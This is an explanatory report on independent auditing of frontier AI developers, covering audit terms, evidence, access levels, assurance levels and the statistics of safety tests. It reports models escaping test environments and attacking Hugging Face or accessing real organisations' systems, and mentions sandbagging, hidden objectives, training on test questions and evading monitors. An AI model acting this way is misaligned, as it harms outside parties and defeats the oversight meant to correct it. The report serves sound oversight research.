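# An international network of independent AI auditors, international organisations and nonprofits to reduce AI risks and share AI's benefits

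## What would an international network of AI auditors and nonprofits do?

The proposed international network would divide the work of overseeing AI among independent auditors, public bodies and nonprofits. Auditors would examine frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. International organisations would make the findings usable in other countries. Nonprofits and public funds would help countries with little AI industry to test the systems they import and to share in AI's benefits. No single treaty or institution currently establishes the whole network. Its parts come from separate proposals, and many have precedents in accounting, aviation and other fields where outsiders have long inspected private firms.

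### The basic terms

The vocabulary comes from product safety and trade. *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sorts checks by who carries them out. A first-party check is one the provider makes on its own product. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, usually a buyer. A third-party check comes from a person or organisation that is independent of the product's provider and has no user's interest in it.

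By these definitions, a consultant who works under the developer's control is still doing a first-party check. ISO/IEC also group consumer-protection regulators with users, so a regulator's test of an AI model would strictly be a second-party check. Writers on AI tend to use the terms more loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for auditing frontier developers, counts government testing as third-party assessment. For most purposes, a third party is a body that neither built nor bought the system.

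Passenger lift inspections show how the remaining terms fit together. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises in *Thorough examinations and inspections of lifting equipment* that a competent person should examine equipment that lifts people every six months, unless a special scheme sets another interval. The examiner may work for the owner, if independent enough to report "without fear or favour", but should not be the engineer who does the routine maintenance, who would then be judging their own work. The examiner checks the safety-critical parts, measures wear, and writes a report that lists dangerous defects and gives the date of the next examination. If a defect is serious, the examiner tells the owner at once and sends the enforcing authority a copy of the report.

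Measuring the wear on a lift's cable is a test. The AI equivalent is an evaluation, which tests what a system can do or tends to do. The whole examination, with its stated requirements and written conclusion, corresponds to an audit. If an outside body then formally states that the lift meets a standard, that is certification; if the manufacturer states this, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. Accreditation applies to the examiner rather than the lift. HSE's *Thorough examination and testing of lifts* (2019) notes that few owners have the skill to examine a lift themselves. They therefore hire an inspection firm, and accreditation by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service is a sign that the firm is competent. "Assurance" is the general name for all these activities.

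An audit is broader than an evaluation, though audits of AI developers rely on tests much more than examinations of lifting equipment do. HSE says that most lifting equipment needs no routine testing as part of its examination, and that some overload tests can damage it. Brundage and colleagues define an AI audit as verifying the developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. A researcher who only scores the public version of a chatbot has done an evaluation without an audit. Audits also vary in depth, which Brundage and colleagues grade in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

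### Why outsiders want to look inside

A ministry or hospital choosing an AI model has the developer's own account of its safety and whatever outsiders can learn by using the product. The developer knows far more, but it wants to release on time, which can pressure its safety staff to narrow their checks or sign off early. Publishing everything would not solve the problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that some details would help attackers get round a model's safeguards, and that others mean little without an expert to interpret them. They found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. The few with more access worked under private contracts, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

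Governments have mostly left AI companies to check themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) surveys rules outside the leading AI powers and counts 136 provisions. Of these, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 for assessment by an independent third party, including some that offer a choice between the two.

Other industries also let companies vouch for the safety of their own products, and it usually took deaths to change this. Brundage and colleagues note that American law required approval of medicines before sale only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. They see the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a result of a regulator letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work under commercial pressure. They rightly do not present older industries as gold standards, since Enron and Wirecard both had outside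 auditors before they collapsed.

Until 2026 the argument rested largely on such analogies. Then several developers lost control of models during tests. In July, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while being tested on their skill at exploiting vulnerable software. The immediate consequences were limited. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity testing, according to *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Meta also disclosed a testing incident. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands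 of security incidents.

Hugging Face had no part in the test that harmed it. The weakness was partly in the arrangements around the models, such as containment and monitoring, which a test of the model alone could miss but an examination of the company's practices might catch. The same events also suggest that outsiders are not automatically safer. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly had an outside testing vendor in common (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*). An auditor with deep access to several developers would be an attractive target and could cause accidents itself, so somebody would have to check its security too.

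One reason to make the checks international is that few countries host a frontier developer. The six companies whose leaders signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls in September 2026 are all American. Other governments can set conditions for what companies sell in their territory, but they have no right to inspect a developer's records in California. Stan Karanasios, a professor of information systems at the University of Queensland, argues that country-by-country laws on single issues such as deepfakes or hacking cannot keep AI under control. In Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026), he offers two models for a global body, the International Civil Aviation Organisation, which sets safety standards, audits compliance and analyses incidents, and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

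### The jobs, and who could do them

Someone has to define what counts as passing before anyone can audit a developer. Lift examiners have industry-standard procedures for most equipment, but Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. International standards bodies could plausibly publish common criteria, because developers and governments in many countries already use their documents. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares the groups that could write the tests behind those criteria. Government institutes can work with classified material and are independent of the companies, but they are expensive. Nonprofits and academics on grants can experiment and repeat each other's work, though with less quality control. Developers have the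 expertise and can write tests cheaply, but they gain from an easy test. It seems sensible to draw on the companies' knowledge while having someone else set the pass mark.

The proposals disagree about the examination itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk American industries and split each audit into three steps: developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. Public bodies did more of the work where the information was sensitive, the company's claims were costly to verify, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could be harmed. In aviation, they are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in the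 most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private auditors could handle company governance, information security and tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs.

Brundage and colleagues would have private organisations, both for-profit and nonprofit, do most of the auditing, including the work that requires deep access. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary specialists and to match the industry's pace, and that a government that already regulates AI and uses it for national security should not also hold the auditing power. Both positions have some merit, and the choice may depend on staffing. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees for this work. Their study describes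 who audits in each industry but does not measure how well they do it. If the estimate is even roughly right, most governments could not do the job alone and would have to rely on private auditors or another country's institute.

Auditors that others rely on need someone independent to vouch for them. They cannot accredit themselves, and the companies that pay them are poor judges of their rigour. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Government backing matters because auditors have little reason to fear an overseer that cannot take away their business.

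An international organisation is well suited to getting audit results accepted across borders, since no national accreditor has authority over another. The usual method is peer assessment, ISO/IEC's term for bodies in a group examining one another against agreed requirements so that each has reason to trust the others' work. National accreditation bodies already cooperate in this way for ordinary certificates. Until the end of 2025 they did so through the International Accreditation Forum (IAF); a notice on IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) now directs readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation. Without such an arrangement, a developer would face a new audit in every country that wanted one, and countries without auditors would have to accept foreign results without a basis for trusting them.

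The Hugging Face attack shows why someone should also pass on warnings. Booth writes that the company reported the attack to local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. A shared channel might have helped it find out sooner, and could have prompted other developers to check their own test environments. Government institutes and an international organisation are better placed to run such a channel than private auditors, who owe their clients confidentiality. The lift rules avoid the same problem by requiring the examiner to send reports of dangerous defects to the authority.

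Nonprofits and public funds have an advantage in spreading testing capacity and AI's benefits. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran the models. They distinguish taking part in a test from controlling it. Free computing credits from a developer or cloud company help evaluators take part, but the provider can withdraw them, whereas a grant gives evaluators control of the resources for as long as the funding lasts. Philanthropic and public money is therefore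 better for testers who may have to publish something a developer dislikes. Benefit sharing, the deliberate transfer of AI access, computing power, skills or income to countries that would otherwise get little of them, also needs funders whose purpose is wider than selling a product.

### Objections

When AI companies check themselves, outsiders can't tell what a company has chosen to leave out. Developers do know their systems best, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed testing incidents themselves, but their openness is little evidence of what a worse-behaved firm would disclose. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that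 even the accord he was praising calls for an external auditor or evaluator.

Another objection, that national regulators suffice, is a better argument for backing audits with law than for doing without them. A regulator with legal powers can impose fines or block a product, which a network of auditors cannot do by itself. But the regulator still needs people who can establish the facts, and countries without frontier developers would otherwise depend on a few foreign regulators to look after their interests. A regulator could also come under political control. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under the White House.

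Audits also take money and time. Brundage and colleagues accept that some burden will always remain, that it grows with the depth of the audit, and that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones carry a burden that their rivals don't. Qualified people are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Brundage and colleagues still expect audits to speed up adoption, since a hospital or insurer could rely on one shared examination instead of doing its own. They base this forecast on other industries, and they say that frontier auditing as they define it did not yet exist when they wrote.

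The most serious objection is that audits could give false comfort. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights nonprofit, is sympathetic to outside assessment, but its paper *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. Accountants call a related problem the "expectations gap". The public takes a clean audit to mean there is no fraud, although the auditor promised much less.

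*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that developers should have to prove their systems safe. Its author, who fears that AI could cause human extinction, thinks outside evaluators reverse this burden of proof by letting work continue until somebody demonstrates a danger. The evaluators also depend on the companies for access, and the author knows of no case where their findings blocked or delayed a model. Readers replied that some AI laws do exist, and that legislators find it easier to require a check when there are already people who can carry it out.

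The evidence so far offers some support to each side. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes, testing models before release, found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Outside testing has changed some models, even if it has never stopped one from being released. Whether it could depends on what happens after a bad result. A British employer who learns that a lift has a dangerous defect must keep it out of use until it is repaired, and an AI audit would need a similar consequence to address the essay's complaint.

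## What does an audit of an AI developer examine?

Brundage and colleagues want the auditor of a frontier developer to examine the models the developer sells, the models it uses only in-house, the computers they run on and how its staff make safety decisions. A lift examiner, by comparison, checks a single machine against standard procedures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls this the broadest audit scope its authors know of. Most outside checks so far have covered much less.

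### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with a contract that sets its scope. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, for example in cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as permanently deleting critical files; theft of or tampering with models and data; and harm that develops through people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms, and found that the list covered all of them except incidents that involved no frontier AI or did no very significant harm. They leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise, to focus on harms that follow directly from what one company did or failed to do.

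The auditor also needs criteria, which can come from the developer's own policies, the law or good practice in the industry. If the auditor checked only the developer's claims, a company could pass easily by making vague ones, such as that it had thought about safety before a release. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing pre-registration from science, in which the auditor writes down the questions, measurements and pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the outcome.

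An audit's scope can also be too rigid. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. Investigators often learn what to ask only after they start, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope during the audit.

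The contract should also state what the auditor may see and how they must store it. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should treat the refusal as a sign that the missing evidence is unfavourable. Auditors can protect the company's secrets by working on its premises or on monitored computers, and by dividing the most sensitive material among team members.

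*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence a reviewer could gather into four tiers. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, records how it carries out its policies. Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff and watching them work, and technical evidence comes from the models, logs and test results. The tiers are most useful together. For example, a reviewer might learn from a chart which executive can stop a release, from emails whether anyone asked for her approval, and from an interview that she felt unable to refuse. Staff may hold back because they fear retaliation or worry about their confidentiality agreements, so Homewood and colleagues suggest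 private interviews and anonymous ways to report concerns.

The auditor then tests the developer's claims. This can mean rerunning some of the developer's tests to see whether the results hold, and running private tests the developer has never seen. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to train models on the auditor's questions without consent, since a model that has learned the answers could pass without being any safer. The auditor also has to check that the model supplied for testing is the one customers use, and watch for "sandbagging", when a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

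An auditor has to turn a mixture of good and bad findings into an overall conclusion. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that the auditor rate each stage in the life of an AI system from 1 to 4 and use the lowest rating as the overall rating. A 2 means that the auditor had enough access and found that the system fell short of baseline industry expectations. A 1 means that the auditor did not have enough access to judge. A developer therefore can't make up for withheld records with good results elsewhere. However, one missing item can pull down the whole rating, so a reader would also want to see the ratings for each stage.

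The audit report should state the audit's scope, level of confidence, conclusions and reasoning, and list anything the auditor could not examine. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in a draft and put its objections on record. Directors would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair.

Follow-up matters more in an AI audit than in a lift inspection, because AI products can change within days. Brundage and colleagues propose examining slow-moving things such as safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing settings automatically. Auditors would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. If those conditions changed, the conclusion would lapse or go back for review. The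 industry has not yet agreed how large a change should trigger this.

### Why examine the company as well as the model?

An auditor can assess one model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe several ways to make it. A developer usually has many models, including research versions and tools for its own staff, which may have wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who looks only at the best-known model may miss a riskier one. A model that was safe when the auditor tested it may become less safe after an engineer relaxes a filter or connects it to a new tool. Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. For instance, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may help with them when software breaks the job into many small steps.

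In the same way, a company may secure its public service well but leave the computers that store its models exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the safeguards the company built around it.

For these reasons they want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as the models. Records of computing use can point to a large training run that the developer didn't mention. Governance includes who can approve a release, how the company responds to incidents and whether its staff feel pressure to cut corners. Examining governance also helps auditors judge how far to trust the other evidence, since a safety document is less credible if its writer stood to gain from an early launch.

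The Hugging Face attack, which began in a test environment, has strengthened this case. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. But nobody has a standard method for combining findings about software, hardware and management into one judgement of a company. Brundage and colleagues say this needs research, and until somebody does it, two competent auditors could judge the same company differently.

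### What each kind of access lets an auditor find

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) set out the terms people still use to debate auditors' access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including its weights and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes as it works. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built and uses the model, such as training data, code, documents and internal test results.

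A black-box auditor, who can only query the model, can still learn a good deal by running standard tests, trying to make the model misbehave and comparing its answers to different groups of people. But nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and Casper and colleagues point out that ordinary tests tend to miss rare failures and hidden triggers. Black-box auditors also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer who knows the test questions could correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

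With white-box access, an auditor can also use the model's internal values to search for inputs that break its safeguards, which is faster than guessing. They can look for signs of knowledge that does not appear in the model's outputs. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to find out whether it has harmful abilities that its refusals hide. Documents show which risks the developer already knows about, so the auditor can aim tests at the gaps.

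*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on querying the system. It treats this black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, because the outputs reflect how the system behaves in practice and querying exposes fewer of the company's secrets. The two papers are largely compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient, but they disagree about how often an auditor needs more.

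Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how far each could see into the model under examination, how many queries it could make and how large it could be, which stood for computing power. The value of access depended on the job:

- To estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, the auditors gained more from extra queries and computing power than from a view inside. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models for this experiment.
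- To catch a developer who passes off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another, access to the inside was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, the first hidden layer that the auditor could see made the crucial difference. On kinds of lie that the auditors had not trained on, deeper access did not always help, while more computing power did.

So an auditor without access to a model's internals may sometimes do nearly as well by using more queries and more computing power. The exact trade-offs probably won't carry over, because the first two experiments used models far simpler than a commercial chatbot and other auditing methods might do better with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which researchers planted a hidden objective in a model. A team with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that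 could only send queries did not.

The experiments did not cover documents or interviews, which are the main ways to learn about a company rather than a model. Only staff can tell an auditor whether they follow the written procedure when a launch is late. Auditors currently have little access to them. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of pilots that had included a single staff interview. *AEF-1*, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, sets access conditions for systems, data and documents. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, it does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who made the system.

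### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AALs that Brundage and colleagues propose indicate how much confidence an audit can give, based on the strength of its evidence. They don't measure how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor. The costs and dates below are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Cost and readiness |
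|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; word probabilities and written reasoning; some documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000; possible now |
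| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view inside key systems; samples of training and test logs; safety documents; incident and computing records; interviews across departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; broken policies in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Full access to all models; training data; any relevant decision, process or member of staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
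| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks on hardware; inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says about itself. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathered directly, but still assumes that the company is not actively lying. At AAL-3 the auditor can look anywhere, and at AAL-4 it assumes that a rich and determined company will try to cheat. Brundage and colleagues have arms control in mind for AAL-4, which might let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

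Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. That group could include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best. AAL-1 is a low bar, and they acknowledge that some standards in other fields would not count such a short engagement as an audit. They consider one of the first examples to be a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models could commit sabotage.

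The upper levels are not ready because an auditor can check what a company shows them but has trouble proving that the company has shown them everything. An engineer can switch off a safeguard in moments or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. One remedy is compute accounting, in which the auditor compares the computing power a company has with the work it says it did and asks about any difference. Another is to reward whistleblowers. Compute accounting is technically hard, and neither remedy is foolproof.

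Secrecy also makes auditing harder, because the records that would convince a sceptic are often the ones a rival would most like to steal. Researchers hope to use zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that lets a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data, but these still take too much computing to be practical at scale. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried a related system that keeps both the model and the test questions confidential, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

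A less technical route to AAL-3 is to put auditors inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and large banks, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that the heads of frontier developers have recently committed to something similar.

The table's dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon after January 2026, so they are best read as hopes. The date for AAL-2 has already passed. The six-day investigation at OpenAI fell far short of AAL-2, and it lacked even some of the access expected at AAL-1 because the researchers could not query the main model.

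### Narrower reviews

Developers see a narrower role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' practice in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which expressly excludes broader AI auditing and checks on legal compliance. In this account, outsiders can confirm the developer's own tests, probe the model by different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Supplying expertise is closer to consultancy than to auditing, since the expert may be designing tests for the developer's internal use.

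The Forum supports outside assessment "where appropriate" and would give assessors only the minimum information necessary. Some of its caution is reasonable, because repeating a developer's tests takes time and computing power, and the results will never match exactly when a model can answer the same question differently each time. The Forum also observes that reviewing documents shows how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they do work. That seems a good reason to let assessors see more than documents. The Forum mainly disagrees with Brundage and colleagues about who controls the assessment. It describes developers choosing when and how deeply to involve outsiders, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and investigate whatever problems they find.

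The compliance review that Homewood and colleagues propose falls between these positions. By May 2025, 12 companies had published a safety framework, a document explaining how a developer will keep severe risks from its models to an acceptable level. A compliance review assesses whether the company follows its framework. Homewood and colleagues treat the framework's adequacy as a separate question. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

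The reviewer first has to turn broad promises into things they can check. For example, a company might promise that its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe, will stay accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues break this promise into controls with yes-or-no answers, such as whether the company has named two people to monitor the safety case, whether it reviews possible threats every quarter, and whether the team meets after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls.

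Some promises are too loosely worded for an auditor to check whether the developer kept them. For example, Anthropic's framework stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, which it could not breach whether or not it consulted anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such wording with a condition under which the company must consult outside experts.

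Compliance reviews are attractive because the company has already agreed to the standard and can hardly call it unfair. Research in other fields also suggests that employees do better work when they expect an audit. The weakness is that the company writes the standard itself and could make it easier to meet. The value of a review also depends on which version the company picks. In the most minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads high-level documents and the company announces that a review took place, so outsiders would learn almost nothing. In the fullest, accountants and AI specialists use all four tiers of evidence every year, and the company publishes a summary and delays some releases until it complies in key areas.

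### One safeguard at different levels

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot blocks 99% of requests for help with making biological weapons. The developer attributes this to a classifier, a smaller model that reads each conversation and stops the ones it flags as dangerous. The auditor first has to find out what the claim covers, such as whether it applies to every language or only to English, and to every customer or only to users of the public website.

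At AAL-1, the auditor could write 1,000 dangerous requests that the developer has never seen and send them to the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot blocks 990, which matches the developer's claim of 99%. The auditor can then switch the classifier off and send the requests again. If the model refuses 980 on its own, the classifier is stopping only ten of the 20 requests that the model would have answered. The developer's 99% figure would not show that the classifier may be a weak barrier against someone who has found a way round the model's own refusals.

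After three weeks of such work, the auditor could fairly conclude, within the statistical limits of any sample, that the version supplied blocked 99% of the test requests, and could describe any ways the team found around the safeguards. The auditor would have to take the company's word that customers get the same version with the same settings, and could not rule out that a more skilled attacker with months to work would succeed.

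At AAL-2, the auditor could rerun the developer's original test and read the logs behind it. The logs might show that the developer ran the test five times and published the best result. The auditor could compare the tested model with the one on sale, and ask staff whether anyone had turned the classifier off for an important customer. Decision records would show whether the developer had waited for the test results before the release. The auditor could then conclude that the safeguard works as described in the products examined, and name any exceptions, though a product outside the sample might still lack the safeguard.

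Auditors cannot yet provide assurance at AAL-3 or AAL-4. At AAL-3, they would also examine the company's internal models, and automatic monitoring would raise an alert if an engineer later made the classifier more lenient. At AAL-4, they could also say with some confidence that the company was not secretly running a copy of the model without the classifier.

A compliance review of the same safeguard might check only whether the company is running the classifier its framework requires. If so, the company would pass even if the classifier stopped only half of the requests that reached it.

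## How much can current tests of AI systems show?

If an auditor sends 1,000 dangerous requests to a chatbot and it blocks every one, the result is evidence that this version, with these settings, rarely fails on similar requests. A ministry considering the chatbot needs to know more, such as how often it will fail among millions of users next year. To estimate this from the test, the auditor needs some arithmetic and several assumptions, and the assumptions are usually less reliable than the arithmetic.

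### What a clean run supports

A run without failures does not mean that the failure rate is zero. Call the true rate p, and suppose the trials are independent, so that each has the same chance of failing whatever happened in the others. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, so n trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how high p could be before a clean run became surprising, and by convention they draw the line at a 5% chance:

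(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3. With no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the chatbot's failure rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, a run like that would happen less than one time in 20. But a rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 trials are too few to establish that. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need three million trials without a failure.

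The uncertainty is wider when the test finds failures. If the chatbot blocks 990 of the 1,000 requests, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A developer who advertises that the chatbot blocks 99% of such requests might therefore be letting through nearly twice as many as it says.

### Why real trials fall short of the formula

Test writers often produce many versions of a few ideas. If the 1,000 requests are 50 questions with 20 wordings each, the model may pass or fail all 20 wordings of a question together. In the worst case, the auditor has only 50 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 6%.

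Repeating a test makes its results more certain, but only up to a point. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report on tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Uncertainty about the agents' success rates fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off. A single attempt would have been less reliable. On a set of 79 hacking puzzles, each of the two models had mixed results on about half, solving the same puzzle on some attempts and failing it on others.

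Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure how hard a problem a model can solve. In November 2026 Google DeepMind launched one that measures reliability. It uses 544 prompts to test whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 2026).

Test questions also differ from what users ask. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, recommends that tests reflect a system's purpose and real user interactions. This is hard before release, when there are few real interactions to copy. Attackers are even harder to imitate because they can keep trying until something works, so a failure rate averaged over a fixed list of requests is a poor guide to whether they will succeed.

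### Other ways a result can mislead

A model can fail a test because the tester allowed it too few tokens, the short chunks of a few letters in which models read and write text. Testers usually cap the number of tokens because each one takes computing power. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with caps well above the usual ones. Scores rose substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics, and the newer models reached higher scores when the caps were high.

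The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated cyberattack that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could finish the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An auditor who stopped at ten million would have wrongly reported that the models could not complete it. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the models needed more than ten million tokens to solve about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks.

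Seah and colleagues doubled the token cap from 2.5 million to 5 million for two openly released models and saw almost no extra successes. They advise testers to find the point where more tokens stop helping before setting the cap. They also found that between 13% and 40% of failed attempts, depending on the model, showed signs of a problem in the test environment, such as a missing file. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

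Even a correct test result can become outdated within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues warn. UK AISI tested two successive versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the later one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. A report on the earlier version would have used the same product name but understated the later version's risk.

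A model's settings can also affect its score. Seah and colleagues varied the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. When they raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on the hacking puzzles fell by about 39%. Removing a tool for running Python programs had less effect than one might expect, since the models often ran the programs through another tool, although they used many more tokens. An auditor therefore has to retest after a developer adds a restriction, as well as after it removes one.

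Tests become less informative as models improve. UK AISI reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of its cyber test suites, which take up to 12 hours. The suite can show that these models are at least that capable, but not how much more they can do.

A test may also measure something other than what it is named for. In the tests by Seah and colleagues, one model scored eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English on protecting sensitive information. The Canadian institute examined this result and concluded that the model was less able to use its tools in Farsi, so it often failed to complete harmful instructions that it had begun to follow. Its higher safety score therefore partly reflected lower ability. The institute expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

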